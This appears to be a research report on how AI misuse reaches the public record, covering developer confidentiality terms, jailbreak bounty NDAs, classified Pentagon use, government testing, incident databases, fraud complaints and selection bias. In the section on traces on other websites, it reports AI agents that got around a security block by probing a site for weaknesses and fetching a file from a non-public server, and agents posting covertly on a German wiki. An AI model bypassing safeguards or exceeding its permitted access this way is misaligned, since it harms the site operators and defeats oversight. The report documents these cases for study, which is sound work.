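Confidentiality terms can change quickly when outsiders know about them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, and let about 50 organisations use it to look for software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Participants had to keep their findings confidential.

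Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who said that partners had asked for the confidentiality protections at the outset. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, objected in a letter that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic loosened the terms, and participants may now share findings with other firms' security teams, government agencies, industry bodies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public if they follow responsible disclosure practices, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

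Gottheimer may not have caused the change. The two articles suggest that Anthropic revised the agreements the week before he sent his letter, though criticism was already growing. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, soon published an account of its own tests.

The terms were probably easier to loosen because the findings concerned flaws in software rather than misuse of Claude. Companies that run the same software benefit from one another's warnings, and a congressman could complain because he knew the programme existed. Nobody makes a similar complaint on behalf of the contractors in the stolen-key case. Still, the episode shows that a duty that sounds fixed may be a request the customer is willing to withdraw.

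### Researchers who sign for silence

Developers also make confidentiality agreements with people who test their models. Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In AI models, these flaws include jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Reports of jailbreaks are some of the best evidence of how easily misuse could succeed, although they are not themselves cases of misuse.

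*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found no reporting channel at 36 percent of the companies, and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Conventional security failures, such as unauthorised access to data, were in scope 91 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for harmful output and 27 percent for jailbreaks. The paper also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these companies. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, which the reporting channels often exclude.

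A company's channel for reporting jailbreaks may come with a nondisclosure agreement. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes the rules of two programmes for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A researcher who finds that the same jailbreak works on several companies' models may not be free to tell the other companies.

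Secrecy makes sense until the developer has fixed the flaw, and for longer if a description would teach someone to make a weapon. It is harder to defend permanently banning researchers from saying that a flaw existed or how long the developer took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave work for safety research organisations, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so they know these agreements from the researcher's side. They want researchers to be able to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a waiting period, and to inform governments and other affected developers.

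Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks requires no nondisclosure agreement, lets researchers notify other companies, and allows publication once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute these more open terms to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the programme after the American government reportedly forced it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 over the model's cyber capabilities. Bounty agreements bind the researcher, so a developer is free to disclose a flaw it has fixed.

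### Which clauses could change

Business customers have good reasons to want confidentiality. A manufacturer may paste an unreleased design into a prompt, and trade-secret law protects the design only if the manufacturer takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Hospitals and accountants have their own duties to keep other people's information confidential. Lawyers' confidential communications with clients are privileged, so an opponent in court normally cannot demand them, but letting an outsider publish them could destroy that protection.

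Customers can also leave. If a developer insisted on reading and publishing too much, some would run a model on their own computers, where the developer sees nothing. Anthropic changed its 30-day rule within three months of introducing it, so the risk of losing customers is evidently serious.

These reasons are strong for the contents of prompts and much weaker for the fact that somebody used an unnamed customer's account for fraud. Four changes would let developers report the second without exposing the first:

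- **Confidentiality.** The contract could exclude facts about misuse from which nobody could reasonably identify the customer or its users. Anthropic's terms need this most, since they have no misuse exception.
- **Abusive content.** OpenAI could drop the condition that it must first have suspended or terminated the customer's access, so that the exception also covers an honest customer with a stolen key.
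- **Data processing.** The customer could instruct the developer in advance to compile and publish statistics on misuse.
- **Logs that the customer holds.** The customer could agree to tell the developer how many alerts turned out to be real misuse, and of what kind.

For individual cases, the developer could show the customer a draft and allow 30 days for the customer to request changes to identifying details, but not to veto the report. In the stolen-key case, the developer might write that a fraudster had used a software company's key for nine days to imitate a building supplier. The report would not mention that the company makes booking software for dentists, because few firms do and the detail could identify it.

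Anthropic can change its standard terms with 30 days' notice. OpenAI can also update its agreement, but updates generally do not apply to order forms that customers have already signed. Large companies tend to buy through order forms, so the new clauses would cover their misuse cases last.

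## Classified use and government testing

Governments also buy AI models, and unlike businesses, they can enforce secrecy with criminal law. They also test models for dangerous abilities and publish only some of the results. Classification accounts for much of this secrecy, but it covers little of what developers discover on their own.

### What officials can classify

The American rules come from Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official with classification authority may classify information only if it meets three tests:

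- The US government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- It falls into one of eight categories, which include military operations, intelligence sources and methods, and weapons of mass destruction.
- The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

Under the first test, developers can publish most of what they find. Anthropic's discovery that the Russian group GTG-20006 was using Claude was sensitive and concerned espionage, but the company made it from its own records. Even if an agency copied the finding into a secret report, Anthropic's original would not become secret.

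Different rules apply when the information comes from the government. If an intelligence agency tells cleared employees at Anthropic which Russian unit a hacker works for, the tip stays classified, and anyone who summarises it must mark the summary as classified too. So if a threat report doesn't name the unit, readers can't tell whether Anthropic doesn't know it or isn't allowed to disclose it.

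If an employee of a government contractor creates information that seems to need classification, the contractor must also protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held government contracts, so a cautious lawyer at either company might submit a finding about a foreign weapons programme before the company publishes it. The agency could still classify the finding only if it passed all three tests for classification.

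Nuclear information follows a much stricter rule. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, Congress kept the Manhattan Project's wartime controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The 1954 Act, reproduced in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982), defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* lists one exclusion, for data the government has declassified or removed from the category.

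This definition doesn't require the government to own or produce the data. Read literally, it covers a bomb design that a physicist works out at home, or one that a chatbot writes. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction against the magazine *The Progressive* over an article about the hydrogen bomb whose author had used no secret documents. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows such a broad rule.

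If a user got Claude to write a workable part of a weapon design, Anthropic might be unable to publish Claude's answer. It could still announce that it had banned the user's account for the attempt.

Britain's rules are similar. The markings Official, Secret and Top Secret apply to information the government handles. The Official Secrets Act 1989 punishes damaging disclosures by officials and government contractors, and in some cases by people who receive leaks from them. Neither the markings nor the 1989 Act normally covers a developer's own discoveries, but the Atomic Energy Act 1946 restricts what anyone may disclose about atomic plants and processes.

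### Which companies serve classified networks

Claude was the first model from a large developer on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and began to replace it.

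In May the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight other companies. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers two tiers of classified network and permits "lawful operational use". But an agreement doesn't prove that anyone is using a company's model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) gives a better idea of actual use, based on remarks by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

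| Company | What is public about its classified work for the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 90 percent of the work had moved to other companies by September 10, 2026, and the rest was due to move that month |
| OpenAI | Has an agreement; ChatGPT is in use on Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Has an agreement; Grok is in use on Maven |
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia | Have agreements |
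| Reflection | Has an agreement, but had not publicly released a model by July |

Anthropic has challenged its exclusion in two courts, with opposite results. A California judge ruled for the company in August. In September, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that a court in Washington had upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, while the California ruling remained in effect.

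### An analyst and his former wife

These lawsuits revealed that a developer may see little of its model's classified use. If an intelligence analyst asked a model on a classified network to search phone-location data for his former wife, that would plainly be misuse, but the developer might not see it, which raises the question of who else could find out.

Anthropic told the appeals court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, that it has "no visibility into how it is used" once Claude is running in classified systems. It said it cannot operate or read monitoring software there and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Anthropic had an interest in stressing these limits, because the Pentagon had accused it of holding an "operational veto" over the military. But Judge Rita Lin listed the same limits among the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the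 Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic's threat reports and ban totals therefore cannot include the analyst. If they never mention misuse on American classified networks, that is not evidence that none occurs.

A record of what he did may still exist. Lin's order describes a monitoring tool in Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security customers, that gives prompts a risk score. The tool cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores, so the government presumably holds any evidence they contain.

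OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a different arrangement, in which the company keeps its own safety systems running, provides its models only through the cloud, and keeps cleared employees "in the loop". Those employees might notice the analyst's search, but their clearances would stop them from telling the public about it. His misuse would be missing from both companies' reports, because Anthropic cannot see it and OpenAI would not be allowed to disclose it.

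Outsiders can't easily check how OpenAI's arrangement works. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that *The Intercept* obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Many are heavily redacted, and only one contract reflects a deployment on classified networks. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) covers a document containing a request to OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The public therefore can't be sure what OpenAI promised about refusals, which might have affected whether ChatGPT would help the analyst.

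Sometimes the public learns only through a leak that the military used a model at all. An unnamed official told Axios that the military had used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that an Anthropic executive had asked the software firm Palantir about it. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners outside routine technical discussions. The official's side was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, so the account is weak evidence of what the company asked.

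### What watchdogs and legislators could see

An inspector general, the internal watchdog of an American agency, could obtain the analyst's prompts. In 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wrote to Senator Charles Grassley about 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems, several of them to spy on partners. The letter described each case without naming anyone. If that agency could publish a count and short case descriptions, the Pentagon could do the same for AI misuse.

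Twelve was probably an undercount, since several of the employees had reported themselves. Inspectors general also have limited independence. The defence secretary can block investigations by the Pentagon's inspector general that touch intelligence or operational plans, though Congress must be told why. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

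Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to conceal a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. The Pentagon could not classify the analyst's search merely because it was illegal, but it might still have a good reason to classify the source of the phone data. Only people who already have authorised access to the information can use the order's procedure for challenging a classification.

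Congress can ask for classified briefings, but its members may struggle to get even basic facts. In July, Senator Warren (2026), a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, complained to the defence secretary that the Pentagon had given Congress no meaningful details of the eight agreements. She asked for the full contracts and for details of their safeguards and of how the military uses AI to choose targets and analyse bulk data about Americans.

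In her ten numbered questions, she did not ask how many prompts the monitoring tools flagged or how many people the Pentagon disciplined for misuse. Those figures would help because the Pentagon has already published usage totals to compare them with. In May it announced that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, and had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. A count of confirmed misuse on that platform would give a rough misuse rate without revealing any military operation.

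A count of misuse would still depend on how officials define it. Warren objects that a standard of "lawful" use could allow serious harm to civil liberties, since the Pentagon can buy large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. An analyst who searched such data for his former wife would probably be breaking the rules, but an office that searched it for protesters might be acting lawfully and so be left out of the count.

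### Two tests with published results

Governments also produce evidence, some of it detailed, about what models could help people do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported one such test on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The institute says this one imitated a company's hardened network, and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

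The institute reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, and that both did original security research. It puts the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra at $168 and says OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. It also discloses what made the task easier: the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Readers can take these conditions into account when judging how alarming the result is.

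Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the group with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

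The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result suggests, because so few people in either group finished. Even if ten people with AI had finished, twice as many as without it, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

Neither study is evidence of actual misuse. The institute was attacking its own network, and the novices were volunteers who presumably meant no harm. Misuse outside a laboratory also depends on how many people want to do it, whether they can get past a model's safeguards, and whether anyone stops them, so an alarming test result may correspond to very few real attacks.

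A reassuring test result doesn't rule out misuse. Someone committing invoice fraud needs a model that can imitate a supplier's emails, and a model could do that well even if it failed every test of hacking and biology.

### Tests that leave only a summary

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), which describes the model's safety testing, says the company relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons, to evaluate nuclear risks. Anthropic does not publish the results, and it doesn't see most of the detail itself. To protect nuclear secrets, the agency gives it only high-level metrics and guidance.

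In 2025, the two organisations announced that a classifier they had built distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests. That figure is for a safeguard and doesn't measure how much Claude knows about weapons.

Some biological tests also reach the public only in summary. In May 2024 the British institute reported that several models had done about as well as people with PhD-level training on more than 600 chemistry and biology questions. It kept the questions private and identified the models by colour instead of name, so readers could not tell which company's model had done best.

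The legal reasons for secrecy are weaker in biology than in nuclear physics. No American law restricts biological information from the moment someone produces it. Obama's order bars officials from classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security, and a private laboratory's results normally fail the ownership test. Results that a laboratory produces for the government can pass, and officials may classify them if they meet the other conditions. A developer that withholds its own biological results therefore usually does so by choice.

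Other government tests are even less visible. Anthropic told the appeals court that the government puts every model through several layers of testing before deployment, but the public has no results to compare. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc".

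### What a summary can hide

There are good reasons to keep parts of these tests secret. A list of questions about making a pathogen shows which steps experts consider difficult, and the correct answers would be enough for someone to learn how to do them. An attacker could use scores by topic to choose a model. Publishing the questions could also ruin the test, since future models might learn the answers in training. Details that are harmless separately can be dangerous when combined, and Obama's order allows officials to classify a compilation if it reveals something that the separate items do not.

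A summary can be accurate and still mislead. If Hong and colleagues had published only that AI made no significant difference, readers could not have known that the trial would probably have missed a doubling. If the British institute had published only the success rate from its cyber range, readers would not have known about the missing defenders or the setup error that it reported. Outsiders cannot adjust for any such problems in the nuclear results, however careful the government's testers are.

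Much of the missing information would not help an attacker. A government could normally withhold every question about pathogens and still publish how many people or questions a test involved, what it compared the model with, whether safeguards were on, and what result would have counted as dangerous.

If parts of the results must stay secret, an outside reviewer could read the full version and publish an opinion on the method, much as the evaluator METR has done with a redacted risk report from Anthropic. Reviewers of the nuclear tests would need clearance for Restricted Data, which some congressional staff already have.

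## Incident databases and other records made by outsiders

Journalists, volunteers, fraud victims and independent researchers all record harm involving AI. They don't need a security clearance or a developer's permission to add a case to an incident database, and a developer's confidentiality duties don't bind them. The GDPR can still apply if they publish personal data, though EU countries exempt much journalism. But outsiders rarely see what a user typed, so they have to work from the harm itself or from what others have published.

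### Two databases built mostly from news

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, which are mostly news articles, with some court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Human editors sort the reports into incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents. Just 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors send in what they happen to read, so the database's coverage depends heavily on a few people's reading habits.

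The OECD monitor's totals were large, at 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, because software collects the entries. It takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. It groups articles within a four-day window, so if a newspaper reports a deepfake scam on Monday and the police arrest someone three weeks later, the monitor may count the arrest as a second incident. The monitor also picks up articles about general trends.

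A researcher's findings can depend on the choice of database. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from a catalogue called AIAAIC, and only 47 from the AI Incident Database.

The catalogues include cases that may not appear in developers' reports. In one, from 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which circulated in messaging groups. The makers of such apps are unlikely to publish threat reports, so the public has to learn about this kind of misuse from victims, police and the press.

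The databases also include many incidents that aren't misuse, such as a school's weapons detector mistaking a bag of chips for a gun. Separating the two takes judgement. Two members of Jiao's team independently classified what had gone wrong in a sample of cases, and the distinction between improper and malicious use was among those they agreed on least.

### How one statement changed a count

Both databases are meant to list particular events, but some general statements are included, and a single one can greatly change a count. Mengesha and colleagues found an example when they asked how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicide or self-harm when American users seek support. Their question concerns how a model treats a vulnerable user, which isn't misuse, but the same problem could distort a count of misuse.

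| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harms counted in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Harms in the OECD entries, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 4 |
| Estimate from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Of the 12 entries for 2025, six concern individual people, three describe safety tests and three are general. Two of the general entries account for almost all of the increase. One comes from an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The other comes from an assessment of chatbot personas that appeared to promote suicide and other harms on several platforms. Judging by the last digits of the total, the other ten entries contribute only about 14 to 25 harms.

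The OECD monitor has the opposite problem, because its many entries cover few separate events. Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories from the 77 entries for 2025, which left three cases.

The estimate in the last row starts from OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to their estimate of how many people in the United States use a chatbot. They then used OpenAI's figures on how often its models respond badly, which they read as about 60 percent of the time until July 2025 and 8 percent by the end of that year. They estimate that relevant conversations tripled while harmful ones rose by a factor of 1.7, so the harmful share fell from about 60 percent to a third.

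Harm grew 1.7-fold, fourfold or at least 5,000-fold, depending on the row. Mengesha and colleagues treat the database counts only as a minimum, and the usage estimate is the best of the three measures of growth. But it assumes other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, and Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. An outside estimate can therefore depend on what one developer chose to publish.

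If a developer published how many accounts it had banned for fraud, and a database added that figure, recorded fraud could jump without any change in fraudsters' behavior. A rival that published nothing would look safer. Counting individual incidents separately from company totals would prevent this.

### What companies told their investors

*Whose Risks Count?* compares incidents with the material risks that companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must publicly disclose. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

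The study merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and assigned each to one of 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations or fraud. It sorted the AI risks in 18,229 filings by 328 companies into the same types. Language models did most of the coding, and their labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. For 1,901 incidents, a company that provided or deployed the AI system had made filings before and after the incident, so the study could check whether those filings mentioned the incident's type of risk.

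Half of the 1,901 incidents (950) belonged to a type that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. Another 845 belonged to a type disclosed both before and after, and 99 to a type disclosed only afterwards. For fraud, scams and manipulation, the share never disclosed was 42 percent. In most of those cases somebody had misused the system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents themselves in their filings, less than 2 percent of the total.

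An undisclosed incident means that the company's filings did not warn investors about that kind of AI harm. The company did not necessarily hide the incident, since every incident in the sample had already reached a public database. It did not necessarily break the law either, because a scam that costs victims their savings may cost a company of Alphabet's size almost nothing. Confidentiality is a poor explanation for the omission, because a general warning that criminals may use the company's AI for fraud would have been enough.

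A match is also weak evidence, because almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The study also had to leave out OpenAI, which was not registered with the commission, although the databases link it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

The share of incidents that companies never disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become more open, or they may have added broad warnings about AI after ChatGPT appeared. The second explanation fits the evidence better, because only 23 incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention what had happened.

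### Complaints from fraud victims

Public bodies that take complaints can learn about frauds too small for newspapers to cover. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has collected complaints since 2000, and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count those involving AI. It lists 22,364 such complaints, with losses of more than $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams.

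The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions AI. A complaint about a fake "AI trading" fund could therefore get the label even if the swindler used no AI. If the three contractors who paid the invoice fraudster complained, their complaints would not get the label, because they don't know that a chatbot wrote the letters. The FBI would probably file their cases under business email compromise, its term for scams that trick businesses into sending payments to a criminal.

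Only 135 AI-related complaints fell into that category in 2025, while people aged 60 or over filed 4,566 complaints about such scams in all. The 135 may also be too low because the FBI's breakdown by crime type adds up to only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints. The label is new, so there is no earlier year for comparison.

The FBI points out that reported losses to investment scams exceeded $8 billion, far more than the $632 million with a reported link to AI. It concludes that many victims do not realise how much AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the figures can't establish it, because the gap would look the same if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

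Many victims never complain. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, told Congress in March 2026 that consumers reported losing over $12 billion to fraud in 2024, but that the true cost could be as high as $195.9 billion. Even the lower figure draws on many sources. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, the agency gathers reports from nearly 180, including other agencies, companies and consumer groups.

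The Consumer Federation of America (2026) has tried to correct the FBI's data for the same problem. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the federation puts AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. Its multiplier for online crime as a whole is similar, so the federation seems to assume that victims of AI fraud complain about as often as other victims. The multiplier can account for victims who didn't complain, but not for those who complained without knowing that AI was involved.

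### Traces on other people's websites

Researchers can sometimes reconstruct what an AI system did from the traces it left on other organisations' computers. In the best examples, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, did things nobody had asked for. These cases aren't misuse either, but they show how much outsiders can discover without a developer's help.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes a dataset that Transluce, an independent research laboratory, built from the records of urlquery.net, which scans web addresses for threats. Transluce found agents that had probed data providers for security flaws after ordinary requests failed. In one case, a security service stopped an agent from downloading a public file from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Minutes later the agent tested the site for a weakness, then fetched the same file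 from a server the institute had not meant for public use.

The earliest agent activity that OpenAI had disclosed dated from May 2026. Transluce found the same pattern from March 6, and activity possibly going back to November 2025. It attributed two of its three main cases to OpenAI's agents because they shared targets, tactics and timing with activity already linked to the company. This overlap is good evidence of who ran the agents, but it does little to explain their behavior, which would require the developer's own logs.

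Another outside group, the Nightingale collective, found that agents had been posting messages on an obscure German wiki. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the incident for weeks. The group then identified more affected websites, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has said that reviewing its logs will take months, so it may not have known about the March activity, but that is a weaker explanation for its silence about the wiki.

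Traces can also expose some misuse, as they did with the Russian group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi. But they seldom show whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

### Where outsiders and developers agree and clash

Journalists, like developers, prefer cases that are new or severe. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to work best for recording sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking victims who can make themselves heard. Slow or scattered harm is much less likely to appear, and governments may suppress terrorism cases for national security reasons.

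Language probably distorts the databases more than it distorts developers' reports. Some of the AI Incident Database's contributors use translation software, but OpenAI can see conversations in any language its users write. It found the "Date Bait" scam targeting Indonesian men that way, which the English-language press might never have covered.

| | Developers' reports | News databases | Fraud complaints | Public traces |
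|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours new or severe cases | Yes | Yes | Less | Depends where researchers look |
| Favours English speakers | Somewhat | Strongly | Mostly American victims | Less |
| Developer can keep a case out | Yes | Only if nobody else reports it | No | No |
| Shows whether AI was involved | Usually | If the news story does | Only if the victim knows | Sometimes |

Agreement between these records is most convincing when they have separate origins. The FBI, which had complaints from victims, and OpenAI, which had the scammers' conversations, both described the fake law firms that offered to recover stolen money. Agreement between the two databases is weaker evidence, because they draw largely on the same news. Some of that news comes from developers, as when the OECD monitor listed Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. Any estimate of a total based on the overlap between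 two lists has to account for their shared sources.

Developers' reports and complaint centres' records differ widely on which kinds of misuse are common. Anthropic's September report contains ten surveillance cases and one fraud, whereas investment scams alone make up about 70 percent of the losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints. Neither mix is likely to be accurate, because a dissident under surveillance by a foreign police bureau would not normally file a complaint with an internet crime centre, and a team that looks for spies is seldom interested in defrauded investors.

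They also show different rates of growth. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares several series, which cover AI failures as well as misuse. Incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, and lawsuits about such systems roughly tripled. A combined index of OpenAI's moderation figures, which include notices from users, content it acted against and child-safety reports, grew about fivefold between 2024 and 2025 alone.

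The company series is not necessarily better. The paper had to exclude one bulk action from 2024 to calculate it, when OpenAI withdrew a feature that made shared chats discoverable and took down the links. That action would have made up more than 80 percent of the measures OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. OpenAI may also have become better at finding violations.

But the number of messages sent to ChatGPT grew almost sixfold over the same year, so a fivefold rise in moderation is roughly what one would expect if users' behaviour and OpenAI's detection had not changed. The database's slower growth could mean that AI systems became safer, or that journalists lost interest in incidents that no longer seemed new. According to the paper, growing underreporting is probably the larger effect. If so, the database misses a larger share of incidents each year, even if its contributors and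 editors work as before.

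## How missing cases bias estimates and policy arguments

A record that misses most misuse can still describe it accurately if the missing cases resemble the published ones. Pollsters get usable results from very few voters because they try to give every voter the same chance of taking part. But misuse cases have very unequal chances of becoming public, so treating the published ones as typical is an error known as selection bias. Collecting more cases in the same way doesn't reduce it.

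### How 2 percent of misuse can fill half the record

The chance that a case of a given type becomes public is its publication probability. Suppose that type *i* makes up a share *s*ᵢ of all misuse and has publication probability *p*ᵢ. In a large record, its share of the published cases will be about

*s*ᵢ*p*ᵢ ÷ (*s*₁*p*₁ + *s*₂*p*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*p*ₙ)

where the sum in brackets runs over every type of misuse. The table applies this to 1,000 invented cases.

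| Type of misuse | Cases | True share | Publication probability | Expected published cases | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer fraud | 900 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 47% |
| Misuse through business accounts | 80 | 8% | 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.4% |
| State-linked operations | 20 | 2% | 50% | 10 | 52% |

In this hypothetical example, state-linked operations make up 2 percent of the misuse but about 52 percent of the public record, and business cases almost disappear from it. The publication probabilities behind these figures are invented, but their order is realistic because developers like to write about notable operations, seldom write about routine fraud, and owe their business customers confidentiality.

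Only the ratios between the probabilities affect the shares. If developers published twice as many cases of every type, readers would have about 38 cases instead of 19, and state-linked operations would still make up 52 percent of them.

Selection can also bias estimates within a single type of misuse. Suppose that 880 of the 900 frauds cost their victims $2,000 each and the other 20 cost $500,000 each. If a small fraud has a 0.5 percent chance of becoming public and a large one has a 23 percent chance, the record will still contain about nine frauds, but about half of them will be large. The average loss is about $13,000 across all 900 frauds and about $257,000 across the published ones, almost 20 times as much.

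### Working back from the record

An analyst who knew the probability that each type of case is published could correct much of this bias by dividing each published count by that probability. If frauds have a 1 percent chance of being published, nine published frauds imply 900 in total. If state-linked operations have a 50 percent chance, ten published operations imply 20. Survey researchers use the same method, called reweighting, when some groups respond less often than others.

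The method becomes unreliable when cases have a very small chance of becoming public. In the example, there is a 92 percent chance that none of the 80 business cases becomes public, and the analyst would then estimate zero. There is a 7 percent chance that exactly one does, and the analyst would then estimate 1,000. Over many years these estimates would average 80, but in any single year they would be badly wrong.

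Reweighting fails completely when cases have zero probability of being reported. Anthropic cannot see how customers use Claude on classified networks, so its reports would contain no misuse from those networks whether the true number of cases was zero or 5,000. Another source, such as an inspector general, might have a better chance of finding them.

Reweighting by type also does not correct for selection within each type. Dividing nine frauds by 1 percent gives the correct number of frauds, 900. But multiplying 900 by the average published loss would give a total of $231 million, when the victims actually lost just under $12 million.

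Nobody outside the developers knows how likely each type of misuse is to become public. A developer could work out part of that probability by comparing, for each type, the number of cases its investigators closed with the number it published. This would account for its disclosure choices but not for the misuse it never detected.

Some conclusions need only a rough idea of how likely each kind of case is to become public. With nine published frauds and ten published state-linked operations, fraud is the more common of the two unless a fraud is at least nine-tenths as likely to become public as a state-linked operation. That is hard to believe of any developer's reports, so a reader could conclude that fraud is more common without knowing either probability.

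### Trends that come from reporting

Suppose the number of frauds stays at 900 a year, but developers hire more investigators and publish more often, so the chance that a fraud is published rises from 1 percent to 2 percent and then to 3 percent. Published cases would go from nine to 18 to 27, and a newspaper could accurately report that they had tripled. If the number of frauds instead fell from 900 to 600 while the chance of publication doubled from 1 to 2 percent, published cases would still rise, from nine to 12.

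Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of incidents depends on how much people use AI systems, how often that use leads to harm, and how likely people are to notice and report the harm. Changes in these three factors multiply together. If use triples, harm per use halves, and the share of harms reported doubles, the count triples even though each use has become safer.

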